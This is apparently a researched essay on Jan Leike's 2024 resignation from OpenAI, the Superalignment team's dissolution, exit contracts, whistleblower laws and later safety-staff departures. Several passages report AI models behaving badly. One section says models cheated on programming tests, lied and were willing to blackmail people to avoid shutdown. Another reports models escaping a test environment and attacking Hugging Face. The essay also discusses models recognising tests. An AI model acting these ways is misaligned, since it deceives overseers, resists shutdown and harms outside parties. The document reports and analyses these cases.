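Leike also wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Superalignment was one of eight areas he named. Several of the others, such as security, monitoring and robustness against attacks, matter for any powerful model, so his complaint went well beyond his own team's budget. He wrote that these problems were hard and that "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there." This is the closest he came to a forecast, but he gave no date and no standard for being ready, so it is difficult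 to say whether later events have proved him right.

Leike's best-known complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said this had happened "over the past years", so in his view it began before the team existed. This is the broadest of his claims and the hardest to check, because he gave no examples, such as a model that OpenAI had released against advice or a review that it had skipped. Murati's testimony two years later supplied only one example.

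He ended by telling OpenAI's staff that the company must become a "safety-first AGI company". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that does most tasks at least as well as people. He said he believed the staff could change the company's culture and that he was counting on them, which suggests that he thought OpenAI could still be fixed. He never mentioned Altman, although people familiar with the company told Vox that week that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman personally.

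Leike criticised OpenAI and the direction it was taking. He did not say that scalable oversight had failed, that an automated alignment researcher was out of reach, or that he had lowered his 85% estimate from the previous summer. He had described to Wiblin two steps for a case in which a dangerous model was close to release, publishing evidence and calling for a slowdown, but he took neither. Perhaps he thought no such model was close to release, or perhaps he felt unable to say more about his former employer.

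### Sutskever's farewell

In his parting message the same week, Sutskever called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki. Taken literally, his assessment of the company was the opposite of that of Leike, his co-leader on the team.

Sutskever's words deserve less weight because he had voted to dismiss Altman only six months earlier, and a farewell note is a poor source for a candid assessment. Lukas Gloor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Sutskever either had given in to pressure to be agreeable or was not especially worried about OpenAI and was leaving mainly for his new project. Hetzner leaned towards the second explanation.

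Sutskever had said only that the project was very meaningful to him. Fortune (2024) reported that he went on to found an AI start-up called Safe Superintelligence. The name suggests he still cared about the problem, and starting his own company suggests he preferred to work on it outside OpenAI. He may have had many reasons for that after the events of November 2023, so his exit is weak evidence about the state of OpenAI's alignment work.

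### OpenAI's reply

In his first response, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

In the joint statement, Altman and Brockman defended OpenAI's record. They said the company had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance before that was popular, and done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely. They expected the future to be harder and pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the previous December to measure dangerous capabilities and require safeguards. They also listed scalable oversight among the hard unsolved problems. The closest they came to a commitment was saying that they did not know when they would reach their "safety bar for releases", and that it was fine if this delayed a release. They did not say where the bar was or who would decide whether a model had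 met it.

The statement contains nothing about compute, the Superalignment team or its dissolution. Mowshowitz found no new information in it. The journalist Timothy Lee, who does not worry about existential risk from AI, had asked more useful questions. He wanted to know whether Altman had decided that AI was not dangerous, or thought the team was badly managed or had the wrong approach, and whether its resources would go to a new effort. If OpenAI had agreed on a test of the plan beforehand, its leaders would have had to answer questions like these before closing the team.

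OpenAI argued that safety work does more good when it is spread across research teams. Axios noted that Google and Meta had reorganised their safety teams in similar ways and argued that the work should not be isolated from other research. This is reasonable, because alignment researchers who work alongside the people training a model can change how they train it, while a separate team may write papers that nobody uses. OpenAI also still had teams devoted to safety, including a preparedness team that studied catastrophic risks.

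Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. I think they have the better argument for this team. Methods for supervising superhuman AI do little for the next product, so a researcher working on them in a product-minded group has to compete with more urgent tasks. A separate team with a public pledge also gave outsiders something to check. After the merger, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the company was spending on the problem.

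In late May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman would help lead. Its job was to make recommendations on safety and security decisions, which is different from research on superintelligence, though Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as the old one.

OpenAI had trouble keeping the people it was counting on. Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, less than three months after he took over alignment. Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, said that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The company also went back to having a dedicated group. The Next Web describes its Mission Alignment team as Superalignment's successor and reports that OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 after 16 months, which means it began about five months after Superalignment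 ended. OpenAI probably would not have wanted a successor so soon if integration alone had been working well.

### Had OpenAI stopped taking safety seriously?

The law professor Peter Salib argued in a Lawfare article, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), that the researchers' departures showed OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. In his view, OpenAI had the best models to study, plenty of money and talent, and a good position from which to raise an alarm if needed. People who sincerely believed AI could be catastrophic would not have left such a place otherwise.

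Salib also considered whether the team had become unnecessary, because OpenAI had solved the problem or had learned that its systems would never be dangerous, and the team's leaders were clinging to an obsolete department. He rejected this because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He also considered whether people inside OpenAI honestly disagreed about the risk. Even then, he said, it was irresponsible to disband the team ten months after founding it to address a threat to humanity, especially while the company's own experts remained worried.

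Leike's next job weakens the first part of this argument. Within two weeks he was doing the same research at Anthropic, a competitor with leading models of its own. He therefore gave up much less by leaving OpenAI than Salib assumed, and his departure mainly shows that he expected to do better work elsewhere. Salib also counted Sutskever's exit as a warning about safety, but Sutskever had lost a power struggle and might well have left anyway. The point about honest disagreement is more convincing, because Altman and Brockman never explained what OpenAI had learned in ten months that made a separate team unnecessary.

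Aaronson gave a more favourable account from inside the team. In two years he never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, and he thought nearly everyone he met was earnest about getting AI right. He admitted that he had mostly dealt with people interested in safety, and that outsiders could fairly ask whether good intentions would survive bad incentives. When a commenter accused Altman of cynicism, Aaronson replied that he had talked to many of the people who left, and that their views of the leaders' motives were closer to his own than to the commenter's. He was a temporary contractor with no equity in OpenAI and, as far as he knew, no non-disparagement agreement, so he had less reason than most to flatter the company.

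The Decoder considers another theory, that OpenAI's managers cut the team's resources because they had come to doubt that AGI was near. But Schulman, whom they put in charge of alignment, had recently said he expected AGI to be possible soon.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* offered what seems to me the best explanation, which is that OpenAI contained factions that weighed safety and products differently. The safety faction wanted the Superalignment team, and the others accepted it as a compromise or for its public relations value. The safety faction then lost power, especially after the failed attempt to remove Altman. This can explain the large pledge, the refused requests and the sincerity of Aaronson's colleagues. It also fits what Leike wrote better than Salib's version does, since a company can put products ahead of safety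 while still believing in the danger.

### Leike at Anthropic

Leike announced at the end of May that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission", Fortune (2024) reported. His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, the same agenda OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out in 2023. Anthropic has also had its research fellows study whether language models can do alignment research themselves, by having the models work on weak-to-strong supervision.

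His fullest public assessment since then is *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". (Transformer's "easy mode" quotation comes from it.) Leike explains that he became quite nervous in early 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and the first models trained this way behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. He described his worries in an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

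He changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing. Researchers give one AI model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and have it try to get the model under study to misbehave. A third model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. Simple remedies had also worked surprisingly well. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at behaviour like that in the blackmail tests, the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

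One objection to the good scores is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, a problem Leike had raised with Wiblin in 2023. Anthropic found signs of such awareness and traced much of it in Opus 4.5 to one set of training data. After Anthropic removed that data, the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. The scores would probably have got worse if they had depended on recognising tests. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and Leike said he could not speak for other companies' models.

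He was much less positive about superintelligence. Researchers can still read and understand what their models produce, and many current methods depend on that. Once they no longer can, he wrote, the work will feel like improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, but had made little progress and did not know why. In the 2023 plan, better oversight was supposed to replace RLHF, so the central technical problem was still open two and a half years later.

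Leike thinks there may be a way to avoid this problem. Some alignment research has numerical results, and his example is the share of the performance gap recovered, the measure from the weak-to-strong paper. An automated researcher could work on those problems without anyone solving fuzzy tasks first. As in 2023, he argues that people only need a trustworthy model that matches them at alignment research, and he expects they will still be able to read its work.

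He considered such a system "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code, running many standard experiments and reading most of the transcripts. But one of his own figures suggests it was still some way off. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that was the most they would give up, and output is proportional to staff, the tools were making each researcher about 11–33% more productive (1/0.9 and 1/0.75). In 2023 Leike had hoped for a hundredfold gain or more, far more than the poll implies, though the tools have improved since the poll.

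A reader who commented on the essay raised a problem that better tools won't fix. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes and miss them when they check each other's work. People can't check every small judgment separately, such as which result looks interesting enough to report, because these judgments are made throughout the process. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate important findings many times, which helps against random errors but much less against shared ones.

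Some of Leike's colleagues were more worried than he was. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. In September 2026 he said that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

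When Leike resigned in 2024, he thought alignment research could succeed but that OpenAI was not giving it what it needed. He took the same research programme to another company and became more optimistic about it, so his resignation is not evidence that alignment research was failing.

Leike wrote in his essay that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about a year and a half after he left, was as well aligned as Anthropic's Opus 4.5. On this measure, OpenAI had kept up with Anthropic, the company he left for, without the Superalignment team. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of his warning about OpenAI's trajectory. It doesn't show that he was wrong about superintelligence, security or most of the other areas he listed, because automated audits of current models barely cover them. The comparison also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked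 the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Leike's employer now gives him an interest in the other direction. He warned Filan about that kind of bias in 2023, and in 2026 he was judging his own company's progress with methods it used to guide training. He was candid about what had not worked, and the abandoned memo shows that evidence can change his mind. But he still did not say what result would convince him that the approach was failing, and the essay has no dates to replace the milestones he gave Filan.

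## What departing staff were free to say, from 2024 to the laws of 2026

Leike's two-word resignation post drew attention to how little the people leaving OpenAI were saying. On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his longer thread, the Vox reporter Piper (2024) gave a reason for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Piper had seen the contract that OpenAI asked people to sign when they left. It included a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and former employees would break the contract just by admitting that it existed.

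### How OpenAI got people to sign

The threat behind the contract was the loss of equity, which often made up most of an OpenAI employee's expected pay. Employees earn equity in stages, and once a portion has "vested" they usually regard it as theirs. Under OpenAI's terms, anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose all of their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

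Vox published many of the documents five days later. A termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative insisted on the deadline. A representative told someone else that not signing "could impact your equity". In return for lifelong silence, people received only equity they had already earned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

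Most people gave in and signed. One who refused and consulted a lawyer then received a different threat. Because OpenAI was private, staff couldn't sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, a sale organised by the company. Under the new papers, a leaver who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. This would leave the equity worth little to its owner, yet OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

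The April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. They also allowed OpenAI to cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov a year later.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted the departures from OpenAI's safety staff, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote that he had left because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly when AGI was near. Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have been a huge sum by leaving without signing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $2 million.

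Kokotajlo left because he didn't trust how OpenAI would act once it was close to building AGI, whereas Leike complained about what it was already doing. In June Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there", as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Neither this remark nor his forecast about OpenAI's conduct is about whether alignment research can succeed. His readiness to lose so much money is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

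Kokotajlo may have kept his equity in the end. After Piper's article, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, even for people who had refused to sign. But he had to decide in April, before OpenAI gave that assurance.

### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised on X on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI announced no change until after Piper's article appeared.

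The documents make Altman's denial hard to accept in full. He had signed the incorporation papers, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon had signed the termination letter. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the clauses, since executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, but OpenAI did not explain to Vox how the clauses got there without his knowledge. In April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a declaration quoted by Fortune (2025). Markov, who by then worked for Anthropic, said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

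OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers in the week after the apology. It also told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), this freed a majority of past employees. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate mutual terms, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed leavers quiet.

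The company was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. This assurance covered people who had joined a competitor but did not address those who had refused to sign or had criticised OpenAI. The company's statement also mentioned only non-disparagement, which is separate from the duty to keep company information confidential. A former researcher could now call OpenAI careless, but might still break a contract by disclosing internal documents as evidence.

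### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others addressed confidential information in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including the former OpenAI employees Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

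The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism of it about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
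4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had conceded part of the first principle by then. The fourth goes much further, since it would let employees decide when to release a company's secrets. The signatories tried to limit it by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, and should not reveal more than necessary. Even so, an employee and a company will often disagree about whether a process was adequate or has failed.

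They justified the request by pointing out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. None of Leike's complaints, for example, alleged a crime. A company can legally give its alignment team too little compute or release a model before its researchers are comfortable with it, so an employee who reports either may have no protection. A US federal statute protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain.

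The letter did not describe any specific dangerous model or decision, and Platformer asked in its headline what the whistleblowers were not saying. The signatories could answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details. Readers therefore had to trust them about much of the danger, without knowing how much evidence they had.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

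Securities law was already stricter about silencing agreements. In 2024 whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers said the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up the money that the government pays to whistleblowers. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

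The SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes it an offence to impose such an agreement, even if nobody is ever silenced. Sayidali and colleagues think AI law needs the same rule, because people obey contracts that no court would enforce. They cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know they are unenforceable. OpenAI's record makes a strong case for such a rule, since most people signed even though the company says it never cancelled anyone's equity.

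### What California protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and has extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from January 2026, found that only OpenAI and xAI, and not Anthropic, were publicly known to be frontier developers at that point.

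All employees of these companies are protected when they report a violation of the law to the authorities or to a suitable superior. SB 53 makes this protection more useful by creating new violations. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and must not make materially misleading statements about those risks. An employee who sees the company ignore its own framework can therefore report a breach of state law. Under such a law, employees might have been able to report OpenAI over its 2023 compute pledge if the company had put the pledge in its framework, or had made it without meaning to keep it.

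A smaller group, the "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report dangers when no law has been broken. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

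California's threshold is very high. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If that employee expected only a break-in at another company, they would probably not have met the threshold, because such a break-in might well kill nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

Researchers disagree about how many people the law covers. Luskin (2025) calls its definition of a covered employee quite narrow in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety and could extend to anyone working on information security, but says courts may have to decide. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The law does not cover contractors,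 although companies often hire them to test models. Its definition does not mention former employees.

Luskin also argues that employees would need more than a good-faith belief in the danger. She is right, but LawAI considers the standard, "reasonable cause to believe," friendly to whistleblowers. An employee doesn't have to prove that the catastrophe would have happened. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The weak point is the fine for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue.

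SB 53 bars developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform directors every quarter. But the law does not explicitly protect anyone who speaks to the public, so it would have done little to protect Leike for his thread or Kokotajlo for his post.

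### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and its protections would not depend on a minimum number of deaths. The table compares the bill with the letter's requests and California's law, using analyses by LawAI and by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026).

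| | Right to Warn letter | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report a danger that breaks no law | Current and former employees | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| How serious the danger must be | Any risk-related concern | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | A substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security |
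| Protected recipients | Board, regulators, independent organisation, public | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors | Superiors, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Protection for going public | Yes | Not explicit | No |
| Protection for vested equity | Yes | Not explicit | Not explicit |

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to a phrase that would protect reports of a danger only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond". The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any action it had taken and argue that the whistleblower had no protection. They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, who are not employees but may see a company misreport test results. Like Sayidali and colleagues, they want Congress to name equity clawbacks explicitly as retaliation. Otherwise, someone in Kokotajlo's position could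 spend years in court finding out whether the law covered the threat OpenAI had used.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The bill was still unsettled in the autumn. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version from the full House with one from a Senate committee. On 12 November, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a continuing dispute over an unrelated provision.

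Other proposals could change how much there is to report. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions. Such a duty would turn some of the risks in the 2024 letter into legal violations, which ordinary whistleblower law covers better. A bipartisan draft from June would have the opposite effect by overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups had already rejected any deal that traded state laws for federal protections, arguing that without those state laws employees would lose much of what they could report.

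### Who is missing from the public record

OpenAI's contract made it very hard to estimate how many departing staff objected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people leave a company and 40 have serious objections. If half of the objectors normally speak up, the public hears from 20. If a contract cuts that to two, an outsider who doesn't know about the contract will double the number of critics and conclude that only four people objected. The secrecy clause made this mistake more likely because it hid the reason for the silence. The contract allowed praise, so the favourable farewells from before the release are also weak evidence of what departing staff thought.

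The people who did speak were not a representative sample either. Refusing to sign was easier for someone with little equity, savings to fall back on or unusually strong fears. Kokotajlo's case is probably better evidence about the most worried employees than about the average one. Leike's position was less clear. He criticised OpenAI before it released anyone, but only a day after he left, so he may not have signed anything yet.

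The release in May 2024 reduced this distortion for people who left later and for most who had already left. Markov and the other former employees who went to court in 2025 spoke more freely. Confidentiality is a different problem, because people can publish their conclusions but not the evidence for them. This may be partly why Leike and Kokotajlo gave so few examples.

The new channels will do little to fill that gap in public. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records act. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the reports the office has reviewed. An employee with evidence that a company's alignment work is failing may now have a safer way to tell the state, but the public will learn little more than that someone made a report.

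## Other resignations, 2024 to early 2026

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024, three months before Leike. He had worked on alignment there for three years and eventually managed four people who studied what goes on inside language models. He listed his projects and the date he left on the forum LessWrong, where he posted as William S. When a reader asked why he had quit, he replied "no comment". OpenAI had given him one of its non-disparagement agreements, and he explained his reasons only later that year, after the company had dropped the clause.

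### Saunders and the Preparedness Framework

Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, traced some of his doubts to an internal debate about the Preparedness Framework. A model at the framework's top risk level, "Critical", might, for example, keep improving itself by doing AI research without human help. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew was Critical. According to Saunders, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether there might be situations where one would want to release such a model.

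Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models at the top two risk levels unless it first reduced the risk. The company agreed, making this one of its firmest tests of a model, and Saunders gave it credit. But the chief executive still made the final decision and could overrule the safety advisers, and it was unclear whether anyone outside the company would have a say. Saunders wrote that many of the people who had argued for the promise, and perhaps all of them, had since left.

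After the board crisis of November 2023, he trusted neither the old board nor OpenAI's leaders. He had planned to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who stayed, but the exit contract ended his remaining trust. He pointed out that the contract could also have undermined the framework, because OpenAI could dismiss a safety adviser who objected to a release, then threaten their equity to stop them from telling the public or the government.

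Saunders also wanted any company that cites its rivals to justify its speed to write down in advance when it would stop racing. He did not expect a laboratory to shut down, since it could move its effort from building more capable models to making existing ones more reliable. No one else who left came as close to asking for a test of the plan. However, the conditions he suggested, such as a large lead or a change in who the rivals are, were about the race and would not show a company that its alignment research had failed.

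He was more specific about evidence that a single model is safe, which he ranked from mathematical proof down to "vibes". He placed evidence near the bottom if developers had patched a model's dangerous behaviour without understanding it, because nobody would know how many similar problems remained. By this ranking, the fall in blackmail that Leike reported in 2026 is weak evidence of safety unless Anthropic understood why the extra training data worked.

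In September 2024 Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) he said that nobody knew how to keep such systems safe and controlled, and that the Superalignment team "had to figure it out as we went along". He said he resigned because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI on their own.

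The most concrete claim in his testimony was that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Most others who left made no claim that could be checked as easily against a company's records.

### Krueger and Schulman

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, resigned on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard about Sutskever's and Leike's resignations. She announced it eight days later in a thread quoted in Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024). She said she shared their concerns but had made her decision independently.

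Krueger's complaints were mostly about how OpenAI ran itself. She wanted better decision-making, accountability, documentation and enforcement of the company's own policies, and more effort to limit its effects on inequality, rights and the environment. Leike had also mentioned effects on society, but he focused mostly on controlling and securing powerful models. Krueger warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them, and she did not want people to treat the two sets of concerns as rival causes.

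John Schulman, Leike's successor, reached a very different conclusion when he left for Anthropic in August 2024. CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'* quotes his statement that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work.

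Schulman's statement contradicts Leike's on support for alignment research, and Schulman had inherited Leike's job. He was a cofounder saying goodbye to old colleagues, which is a reason to discount some of his praise, but he didn't have to raise the subject. The two men may both have been right, if OpenAI gave alignment research more support after Leike embarrassed it in public. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months and joined Mira Murati's start-up, so his moves are a poor guide to where he thought alignment research had the best support.

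### The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, so their exits don't show what they had concluded about the company. Some commentators still counted them with the people who resigned. For example, the Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* (2024) says that they and Sutskever started the exodus that Leike joined.

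The reported reason was leaking, and Hetzner repeats it in Aschenbrenner's case. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI. He said he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comments. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

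Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI was really punishing him for a memo in which he wrote that its security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. After a serious security incident, he gave the memo to members of the board, and OpenAI formally warned him for doing so. He said the company later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

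An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his dismissal, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Izmailov has given no comparable public account. Saunders' testimony about access controls makes Aschenbrenner's worry about security more credible, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired him. The dispute was about secrecy and theft, and neither side said it was about whether the team's alignment methods worked.

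### How many safety staff had left by August 2024

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own exit had exposed the contracts, told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. This was one former employee's estimate, and because he had left in April, he was counting the later departures from outside. Goldman's article does not list the 30 people or define who counted.

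Goldman did name eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike or around the same time: Schulman, Markov, Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills, Jonathan Uesato and Yuri Burda. Kirchner, Burns and Wu co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper. Four of their co-authors had already left by May, so seven of the paper's twelve authors were gone within nine months of publication. This count doesn't depend on Kokotajlo, and the rate of departure is even higher among the people behind the team's main result.

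People often leave fast-growing start-ups, so it helps to compare the figure with earlier departures from OpenAI. The newsletter Obsolete looked at four papers that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had co-written in 2019 and 2020. Of 29 authors who worked at OpenAI when the papers appeared, five were still there in October 2024, which means roughly a third left each year. The safety staff Kokotajlo described shrank much faster, losing nearly half their number in several months, even though the older group included people who had left to found Anthropic.

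An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. The spokesperson did not confirm or dispute the numbers.

Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them. Schulman, who was on the list, had publicly given a different reason for leaving. Kokotajlo also said that some of the former Superalignment staff who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Leike, Schulman and Markov all went to Anthropic, so some of the departures were not losses to alignment research.

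Kokotajlo had a more specific grievance about OpenAI's opposition, in August 2024, to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Under what he called the plan "as of 2022", AI companies would measure the long-term dangers, commit voluntarily to what they would do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and let governments use those commitments as a template for law. He called OpenAI's opposition to the bill "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

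### Miles Brundage and AGI readiness

Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. He had run its policy research before becoming senior adviser for AGI readiness, a job that involved telling executives and the board how well prepared they were. His teams started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and produced its first system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model.

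Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He meant ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for people's benefit. This covers much more than alignment, since a company with a perfect alignment method could still be unready if thieves could copy its models or no government knew how to regulate them.

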